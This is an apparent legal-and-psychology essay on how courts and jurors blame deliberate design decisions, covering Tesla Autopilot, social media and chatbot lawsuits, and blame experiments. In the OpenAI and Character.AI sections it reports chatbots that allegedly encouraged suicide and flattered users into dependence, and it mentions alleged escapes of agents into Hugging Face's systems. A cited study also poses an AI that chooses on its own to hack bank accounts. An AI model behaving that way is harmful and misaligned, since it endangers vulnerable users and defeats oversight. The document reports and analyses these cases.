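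Vidmar notes that Exxon funded much of this research and then cited it in litigation, but he says the studies should be judged on their merits. He also compares them with real verdicts in Florida, where state courts produced an average of only about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. Slightly over 7 percent of those, or one or two a year, were in product liability cases. Viscusi's percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often real juries punish manufacturers. His participants had read about a fatal defect that the company could have fixed, whereas most lawsuits never reach a jury decision on punishment.

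Viscusi surveyed people individually, without the group deliberation that takes place on a jury. This is a real weakness of his studies, but it doesn't show that they exaggerate how much a jury would award. Although MacCoun reports that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, Feigenson describes mock jury experiments in which deliberation made awards both larger and more variable. Those experiments belong to the series that Vidmar criticizes.

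### Deliberation as the wrong, or as proof of knowledge

These verdicts can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the company did wrong by deliberating, because nobody should weigh customers' lives against money. The other is that it did wrong by leaving a serious danger in place without a good enough reason, and the record of its deliberations matters only as proof of what it knew and why it went ahead.

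The legal test supports treating deliberation as proof of a culpable state of mind. In California, the test is whether the defendant was aware of the danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. A drunk driver can meet that test without having analyzed the risk, and so could a carmaker whose managers read the crash test results but never estimated how many people would die.

The *Grimshaw* opinion is more ambiguous. The California Court of Appeal faulted Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", which could be read as objecting to any such comparison or only to how Ford struck the balance. The second reading is more convincing, because the jury had also heard that Ford was not required to build the safest possible car, and no carmaker can decide how much safety is enough without comparing it with something. It is much easier to justify spending $15.30 to protect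 people from burning to death than doubling the price of a car to prevent an extremely rare accident.

Jurors have given both kinds of reason. After the Anderson verdict, one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them", which is an objection to the analysis itself. In an earlier case, a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages after a man burned to death in a GM pickup truck, although an appeals court later reversed the verdict. Viscusi notes that those jurors kept saying "they knew" about GM when a reporter interviewed them.

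Viscusi's main comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the companies differed in what they knew as well as in how they decided. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was insignificant, while the others had estimated how many people would die. If participants punished those companies more severely for knowing that people would die, they were applying the law's test fairly well.

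The follow-up study provides some evidence that knowledge matters more. The median award was $1 million against the company with no study and $3 million against the company that ignored its engineer's study, even though the latter had not used the study to trade lives for money. (Participants may have disbelieved its denial.) The median was also $1 million when the company described a series of such analyses and explained what they had achieved. People who considered deliberation wrong in itself should have punished that company more, because it had deliberated most.

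A better test would present jurors with two companies that both estimate ten deaths and accept them for the same reason, but one decides in a ten-minute meeting and the other after a year of study. If jurors punished the slower company more, they would be treating deliberation itself as a wrong.

The choice between these interpretations affects what evidence a jury should see. Viscusi proposes a rule for companies that follow federal methods, use the official value of life and find that a safety feature fails the cost-benefit test. Such a company should be able to show its analysis to the jury, but the plaintiff should not be able to introduce it. This makes sense if jurors punish companies just for analyzing the risk. But if the analysis is evidence of knowledge, the proposal would let a company withhold a document showing that it had expected people to die.

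A fairer approach would be to admit the analysis as evidence and tell jurors that making it is not itself a reason to punish the company, as Simons's view also implies. Viscusi's failed experiment with instructions gives reason to doubt that jurors would comply, but he asked them to apply an economic formula, and this instruction would be much simpler.

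## Design choices as evidence in lawsuits over AI products

A plaintiff who seeks only compensation from a manufacturer doesn't have to prove conscious disregard, and often doesn't have to prove carelessness either. It can be enough to show that the product's design was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In principle, a plaintiff could win such a case without using any of the company's internal emails. But in the recent lawsuits over driver assistance, social media and chatbots, plaintiffs have relied heavily on what the companies knew and decided before anyone got hurt.

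### What makes a design defective

A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every unit has it, whereas a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked weld, affects only the units that were made wrong. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes the two tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

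Suppose a carmaker could fit a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road. Fitting it in 400,000 cars at $50 each would cost $20 million and prevent three deaths, a benefit of about $39 million at the federal value of $13 million per death prevented. On those figures, a jury could well decide that the car is defective without the camera. The car and the company's liability for compensation are the same whether the managers did this calculation and ignored it, got it wrong, or never thought about cameras.

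Courts had practical reasons for not requiring fault. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit a man on the head. California's supreme court held that he could recover damages without proving that the manufacturer had been negligent. Justice Traynor reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people injured are powerless to protect themselves. This reasoning justifies making a manufacturer pay even if it did nothing wrong, so a finding of defect is weak evidence of culpability.

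In practice, the risk-utility test is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, since both compare a precaution's cost with the harm it would prevent. Florida brings the two even closer with a statute that requires jurors to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the company made the product. California is tougher on manufacturers. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a plaintiff there can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

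All of this assumes that software counts as a product, which is not obvious. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in charge of California's coordinated social media cases, dismissed the strict product liability claims against the platforms but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. Whether an injured person has to prove fault may therefore depend on whether a judge classifies the app as a product.

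### Why plaintiffs want the records anyway

The most useful evidence for a plaintiff is often a record showing that the company considered a safer design and rejected it. Without such a record, the plaintiff has to hire experts to describe an alternative, and the defendant can attack their design as speculation. The company will find it much harder to call a design impractical if its own engineers proposed it and estimated its cost. State officials who sued Meta in 2023, for example, alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had vetoed a ban on filters that simulate cosmetic surgery, although his staff had warned that the filters could harm teenage girls.

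An internal warning is mainly evidence that the company knew of a danger. It matters most for punitive damages, less for whether the company should have warned its users, and least for whether the design was defective. But large companies receive many warnings, some of which conflict. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that testimony in a 2026 New Mexico trial revealed that Meta had encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make it harder to investigate child predators. Encryption also protects children's messages from hackers, so overriding the warning doesn't by itself show disregard for children. Whether Meta showed disregard depends on what else it considered and whether it could have reduced the danger in another way.

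A shortened safety test is a different sort of evidence, because the complaint is that the company thought too little. A team that cuts its testing from three months to one week will usually know less about its product at release. That points toward negligence on the Model Penal Code's scale, unless the managers realized a week was too short to find serious dangers and went ahead anyway.

Safety improvements made after an injury can also become evidence. Most American courts don't let a plaintiff use them to prove that the earlier version was defective, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. California's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that this restriction does not apply to strict liability claims. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a teenager who had died sued the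 company. Under the California rule, those controls could become evidence that a safer design was feasible.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

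McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who also sued Tesla. They argued that the car should have had three features:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that kind of road;
- a camera to check that he was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The plaintiffs' lawyer Brett Schreiber said that Tesla designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but "deliberately chose not to restrict drivers from using it elsewhere". He was accusing Tesla of a choice made at design time. Geofencing, which would have imposed that restriction, is probably the best of the three examples because Tesla's cars could already determine their location, and General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver's attention.

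The braking theory is weaker. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that tests showed that none of the most advanced 2019 vehicles could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed, and that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable car with all three features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that a car designed to detect hazards outside its lane would be more likely to brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind might then hit it. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they chose to delay emergency braking.

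In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury set total compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory of defect but warns that the award might not survive an appeal.

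Punitive damages are the part of the verdict that concerns culpability. Tesla says Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", and that its conduct came nowhere near this because it met or exceeded industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers. It also relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. If that is right, the two courts disagreed about whether the same design choices could justify punitive damages.

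Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla despite considering the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. This objection is weak because McGee's recklessness doesn't determine how bad Tesla's own decision was. Tesla's argument about the amount may be stronger. The punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, and Tesla says a Florida statute caps it at three times that share, or about $128 million.

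Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in early 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups filed briefs in July, and the appeal was still pending that summer, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek reports that James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is suing OpenAI, also supports Tesla.

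### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

As far as published reports show, no jury has decided a case about a chatbot's design. The most similar cases to go to trial concern social media, where companies also made deliberate choices about software that millions of people use.

In Los Angeles, a woman known in court as K.G.M. sued several companies, alleging that their platforms had made her a compulsive user from the age of six and damaged her mental health. She blamed features including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube as defendants. According to Crowell & Moring, her lawyers presented internal documents showing that executives knew about and discussed addictive effects on children, and evidence that the companies had "deliberately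 designed their products to entice and hook young users".

On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta owing 70 percent of each and YouTube 30 percent. The jurors were not unanimous. They reached the verdict on their ninth day of deliberations, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

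The jurors made separate findings on carelessness and on more serious misconduct. On the form for YouTube, reproduced in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026), they agreed that the company "knew or should reasonably have known" that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors. A company can meet that standard even if nobody there noticed the danger. On a second *Verdict Form*, they found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". This is California's test for punitive damages, and conscious disregard of users' safety can satisfy it.

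Some accounts overstate this finding. Lanier Law Firm, which represented the plaintiff, states in *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that the jury found malice, oppression and fraud. The verdict form offered the three as alternatives in a single question, so the jury's answer doesn't establish that jurors thought either company had committed fraud, let alone that it wanted to harm children.

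Judge Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), another source from the plaintiff's side, quotes her ruling that the evidence supported a finding of "willful and conscious disregard" by Meta. She also cited substantial evidence that Google's YouTube had put profits ahead of the safety concerns of its minor users. Huamani's *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

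The New Mexico jury reached its verdict against Meta a day before the Los Angeles jury did. It found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and it imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The penalties totaled $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. State law allows these penalties only for willful violations, so this verdict also included a finding about Meta's state of mind. But a company can willfully mislead people about a product without having designed it badly.

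Some other large claims have settled without any finding about the defendants' state of mind. Four companies paid a Kentucky school district about $27 million shortly before the first federal trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with states over teenagers' mental health (Olson 2026, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*).

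### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months in intense conversations with them before he killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that developers had intentionally given such systems "anthropomorphic qualities" to blur the line between fiction and reality, and that the founders had left Google to release technology that Google had considered too risky.

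In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. For example, a plaintiff could complain that the app didn't verify users' ages. A judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the design was defective or whether anyone had knowingly accepted a danger.

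Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, without disclosing the terms. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, treats the settlement as part of a broader legal shift against AI companies. The settlement is weak evidence about culpability, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial over a child's death would be terrible publicity even if it won.

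### OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it at length. He died in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach". Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for strict liability, which requires a defect, and negligence, which requires a lack of care.

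The Raines called the death of their son, Adam, "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch it ahead of a Google event in May 2024. They also say that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but the conversations still continued.

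In October 2025 Adam's parents added a more serious accusation. OpenAI had previously told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, but the parents alleged that it relaxed those instructions twice in the year before Adam died so that the model would stay in the conversation. If so, OpenAI replaced a safer design that it already had. But refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager may also do harm, and a company could relax such a rule on clinicians' advice. A jury would need to learn OpenAI's reasons at the time.

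In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines also sue on Adam's behalf as his successors, so they can ask for punitive damages even though California bars them for wrongful death. Their lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to prove conscious disregard as well as a defect.

Many similar lawsuits followed. In one, Zane Shamblin's family says that ChatGPT responded with an affectionate farewell when he indicated that he was about to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the exchange. On February 3, 2026, Judge Murphy ordered a group of the California cases, including *Raine*, to proceed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the group. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions,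 endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely assuring the public, and parents in particular, that its product was safe. The states say the product gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and assisted with violence and suicide. They also say that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with "insufficient safety testing" even though whistleblowers had raised concerns, and that it deliberately made some models flattering so that users would become dependent on them.

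Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and several complaints cite the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same accusations, all of which remain unproven.

### The companies' defenses

The defense that a user misused the product has had mixed results. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom let the main design claims go to trial, and McGee's misuse then reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but didn't eliminate it. The outcomes probably differed because driver-assistance systems encourage inattention and the *Benavides* plaintiffs were bystanders who hadn't misused anything.

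Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI has raised the same defense in *Raine*, along with a limit on liability in its terms of use. OpenAI says that Adam broke its rules and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No court appears to have ruled on this. The evidence of repeated referrals is relevant to whether OpenAI disregarded users' safety. The argument that he broke the rules is less persuasive, because a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that a desperate teenager will try to get around them.

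A company can also argue that its design did not cause the harm. Tesla said McGee was the sole cause of the crash, since he was pressing the accelerator and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The jury evidently disagreed. Judge Kuhl rejected Meta and YouTube's causation argument because the design only had to be a "substantial factor" in K.G.M.'s harm, not the only one.

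Causation may be harder to prove against a chatbot's maker, because a suicide or a deliberate killing is a free choice that can break the causal chain. OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anybody. The argument is weaker in a case like *Raine*, where the system allegedly recorded hundreds of signs of danger.

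Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. Judge Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, which is a narrower ruling than deciding that chatbots have no constitutional protection. Judge Kuhl rejected a free speech defense after a full trial, as MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports. In the Florida State University case, the widow of one of the victims has asked the court to reject OpenAI's free speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

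Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Kuhl held that it doesn't cover a company's own design choices, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. An appeals court may find it harder to separate design from content, since infinite scroll presumably holds people's attention only if the posts interest them.

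AI companies are less likely to succeed with a Section 230 defense, because a chatbot produces its own text instead of displaying someone else's. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defense for chatbots. Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, so her ruling is not an example.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the family already had a related case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not decide any of these defenses or whether ChatGPT was defective.

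AI developers can also argue, as carmakers mostly cannot, that training produced the harmful behavior and nobody chose it. No court seems to have ruled on this argument. It should make little difference to a strict liability claim, because an unintended flaw is still a flaw in the product. It is more relevant to punitive damages, since a company can't consciously disregard a tendency it is unaware of.

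How far the argument goes depends on what happened between training and release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Its own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Nobody wrote a rule telling the model to flatter people. But some expert testers had said before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because ordinary users liked it in trials. The flattery was learned, while the reward and the release were choices. (Adam Raine died before this update, so it cannot have contributed to his death.)

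### Known risks and failures of care

The lawsuits differ in how much depends on a company having knowingly accepted a danger:

| Case | Failure of care or defect | Choice to accept a known risk or mislead people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Found by the jury | Basis of the $200 million punitive award | On appeal |
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Found by the jury | Jury found malice, oppression or fraud | On appeal |
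| New Mexico against Meta | Not the main issue | Jury found that Meta misled consumers | $375 million penalty |
| Garcia against Character.AI | Alleged | Alleged | Settled |
| *Raine* and related cases | Alleged | Alleged | Pending |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Alleged | Alleged, mainly as false safety claims | Pending |

In both injury cases that went to trial, the plaintiffs could have won compensation without proving that anyone knowingly accepted a danger. Both juries found that someone had, and the damages that depend on that finding make up about 82 percent of what Tesla owes and half of what Meta and YouTube owe. Neither jury had to decide how long anyone had deliberated.

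If a jury in *Raine* believes only that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too hastily, it will probably treat the case as negligence. To punish the company, it would also need to believe, for example, that the people who relaxed the instructions on suicide understood the danger to users like Adam and had no good reason to accept it.

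## How people blame planned decisions and the developers who make them

The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Benavides*, *Raine* and the Los Angeles social media case all called the companies' design choices deliberate, presumably because they expected jurors to disapprove more of deliberate choices. Lin relies on a similar expectation when he contrasts the programmer with the startled driver. Psychologists have tested parts of this expectation, and longer deliberation does not generally seem to make people condemn a wrongdoer more. Researchers have also run many experiments on how people divide blame when a machine causes harm, although fewer of these cover the developer.

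### Quick and slow wrongdoers

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 students and local residents in Berkeley about two men who each find a wallet full of cash outside a grocery store. Justin decides quickly, while Nate decides only after long and careful deliberation. Participants thought Justin had worse moral character than Nate when both men kept the money, and better moral character when both handed in the wallet.

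People apparently treat speed as a sign of certainty. A man who agonizes before stealing presumably has some decent motives against it, but a man who pockets the money at once seems to have none. In a second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, who is struggling to support two children. Her rich employer, who has taken a suspicious interest in her son, offers to triple her pay if she lets him adopt the boy. Participants condemned Pamela more for accepting after three seconds than after three days. They also inferred that she cared more about the money and less about protecting her child when she accepted quickly.

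These results conflict with a well-known study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), whose scenario is closer to a company's situation. They described a hospital director who must choose between paying for a sick boy's transplant and buying equipment. Participants judged the director more harshly the longer he thought about it, whichever he chose. Tetlock argued that people treat trading a life for money as taboo, so they think it is wrong even to consider the trade. This would explain why Viscusi's mock jurors gave larger awards against carmakers that had compared lives with costs.

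When Critcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with 181 students, they found the opposite. They used Tetlock's wording for the version in which the director lets the boy die, and asked questions such as whether the director deserved to lose his job. On a nine-point scale of harshness, the quick director averaged 4.15 and the slow one 3.39. In a modified version, participants compared two directors and again thought worse of the one who had quickly let the boy die.

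This reversal is hard for the taboo theory to explain, but it may not help companies much. Tetlock described the slow director as finding the decision very difficult and the quick one as finding it easy, so the experiment varied the director's reluctance as well as his speed, whereas Pamela's story varied only the time. A cost-benefit memo normally records no reluctance, so a company could take a year over a decision and still seem untroubled by it.

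Most of these measures concern moral character, which is not quite the same as blame, since a person of good character can deserve blame for a lapse. In a 2013 article for trial consultants in The Jury Expert, Critcher and Inbar describe a study that asked 410 people about both. In its scenario, Kathy promises her husband not to tell a friend about an affair that the friend's husband has ended, and then tells her. Participants judged Kathy much more harshly if she called the friend immediately than if she thought about it for a day first. They were somewhat more lenient if she broke her promise in anger after the friend insulted her.

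Older research seems to support Lin instead. Caton Roberts and colleagues found in 1987 that people gave harsher verdicts to defendants who had planned their crimes more. Critcher and Inbar suggest that the judgment depends on how the wrongdoer used the time. A man who takes a month to decide whether to join an embezzlement scheme looks torn, but one who joins at once and then spends a year working out the details looks committed. They have not tested this explanation, but it is plausible and resembles Ferzan's view that planning a crime can show that a person identifies with it.

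If they are right, the length of a design project will have little effect on how people see the developer, because most of that time goes into building the product. Managers should look better if evidence shows that they argued for weeks about whether to accept a known danger, and worse if it shows that they set the launch date in January and spent the spring looking for ways around the safety review.

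These findings do not settle the comparison between Lin's programmer and his driver. Justin, Pamela and Kathy could all have taken longer to decide, but the driver could not. Critcher and colleagues acknowledge that their studies don't address people who must decide quickly. They suggest observers might see a forced choice as less revealing, because of the pressure, or as more revealing, because the person had no time to hide a selfish motive. The experiments also involve people who knowingly did something wrong, which the driver did not do and the programmer may not have done.

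### Having time and still getting it wrong

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment whose scenario is closer to an engineering mistake, because nobody in it seems to mean any harm. On his first day at a company, a man learns that his office doorknob jams if he turns it counterclockwise. He turns it that way anyway, and a co-worker spends the day trapped in the office. In one version he is late for a meeting and grabs the knob immediately, and in the other he is early and hesitates before turning it.

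Forty people rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame a man deserved for turning a knob the wrong way. Whether he acted quickly or hesitated first had no detectable effect on their ratings. A separate group of 41 predicted which way he would turn the knob, without knowing what happened. If his doorknobs at home turned counterclockwise, they thought he was much more likely to turn it the right way after hesitating than when acting quickly. So the second group expected the extra time to help, but the first group did not blame him detectably more when he had that time and still failed.

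Gershman and colleagues suggest that once people know someone made the wrong choice, they assume he acted out of habit, whether or not he hesitated. That explanation wouldn't apply to a developer who spent a year designing a braking system. The experiment's forty participants are also too few to rule out a small effect, and being locked in an office for a day is a minor harm compared with a death. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people would overlook the extra time a developer has to think.

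The same researchers did find that distraction reduced blame. When the man was thinking intensely about a meeting with his boss, 41 participants gave him an average of 39 points of blame. When he was focused, they gave him 49. This fits the idea that people partly excuse someone whose attention is elsewhere, and it suggests a reason to blame the panicked driver less that doesn't require blaming the engineer more for being calm.

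Time could still increase blame indirectly. According to the path model of blame, an influential account by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, people first ask whether someone caused a harm and did so intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, they consider whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and could have done so. A developer with a year to spare can prevent many harms that a driver could not. People who blame her for a preventable flaw may be responding to what she could have done with that time. If so, the extra time should not increase their blame for a flaw that no amount of testing would have revealed.

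### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

A direct test of Lin's intuition would compare two stories in which the same person, with the same knowledge, causes the same harm, and only the timing of the choice differs. No published experiment appears to do this. Experimenters usually compare a human driver with a self-driving car, so their stories also differ in who made the decision, how many people were involved and what they could see.

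McManus and Rutchick's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* comes fairly close to testing how choosing in advance affects blame. Participants read about a crash that killed either the driver or two construction workers. The car was either ordinary or self-driving, and either the manufacturer or the owner had programmed the self-driving one. How responsible participants thought the "driver" was depended on these features. McManus and Rutchick interpret this as evidence that people care about whose choice it was and whether that person actively caused the harm. An owner who programs a car chooses in advance, unlike a driver who steers one, but the owner also leaves the car to carry out the act, so either difference could affect people's judgments.

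People also make different choices when they have more time. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people whether a self-driving car should kill a pedestrian or its own passenger. They analyzed answers from 609 people. Among those with a five-second limit, 21.5 percent chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those with a 30-second limit. If people blame real programmers more than real drivers, it may partly be because programmers reach different decisions, rather than because they take longer to decide.

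A simple experiment could test whether planning a decision in advance changes how much people blame the person who made it. Participants could read about a railway controller who diverts a runaway wagon onto a siding, where it kills a worker. In one version she presses a button as the wagon approaches, and in the other she sets the points a month earlier to divert any runaway automatically. In both versions she knows only that there is a one-in-ten chance of someone being on the siding. Blame ratings on a 100-point scale often have a standard deviation of about 30, so about 140 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

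### The nearest human

Even if people condemn planned decisions, they may not blame the person who planned them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

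The Tempe crash is limited evidence of how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Vasquez was convicted and Uber never faced charges, but prosecutors decide whom to charge partly by what they can prove, and Vasquez was looking at her phone. A stronger test would ask ordinary people to assign blame for a crash to which the human and the machine both contributed.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars where either a human or a machine was in control and the other could intervene. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people took part, and they blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made a mistake. If only one had, they mostly blamed that one. This is fairly good evidence for a crumple zone in shared driving, although it doesn't establish that the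 human drivers received more blame than they deserved.

Other researchers found the opposite for self-driving cars. In two studies published in 2021, Matija Franklin and colleagues compared automated cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes. People assigned less blame when the situation was difficult, but they blamed the automated car more than the human even when the situation was harder for a machine. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports a similar pattern in five of six matched accidents. In the sixth, people blamed the human driver much more, and a follow-up experiment traced this to how likely a human was to have foreseen the accident.

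This exception suggests that people blame whichever of the human or the machine they think could have avoided the harm, rather than simply holding machines to a higher standard. They seem to judge this by what they believe each is good at. This is roughly what the path model predicts. People may assign blame unfairly if those beliefs are wrong, for example if they assume that a car can see through fog.

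Noa Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) ran two studies of what human drivers and self-driving cars should do when somebody will be hurt whatever the car does. People judged them similarly in most situations, but had a stronger preference for the self-driving car to minimize harm. In a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, participants blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. People may therefore blame a developer who programs a car never to trade one life for another, as the German ethics commission recommended, more than a human driver who acts on the same principle.

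Few of these experiments bear directly on the people who design machines. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2023) asked about designers in three studies with 1,153 participants. People blamed designers and users more when they thought an AI system's decision was unfair or harmful, but these judgments had little effect on how much they blamed the system itself. Blame for the system depended mostly on whether people thought blaming a machine was sensible. This suggests that people can be annoyed with a machine while judging its designers on more ordinary grounds, such as unfairness and harm.

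### Adding the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on developers. Every story involves the theft of millions of dollars from a bank. In the basic version, a user named Henry asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much it caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Fifty people gave the AI 78 points of blame and Henry 45.

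In a second study, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| Who decided what | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

People shifted much of the blame from Henry to the AI when he no longer specified the crime, but giving the AI even more freedom made no difference. In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Henry for money and he chose to hack the bank. He received 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI had received for the same choice. This suggests that people do blame machines but may blame a human more for the same decision.

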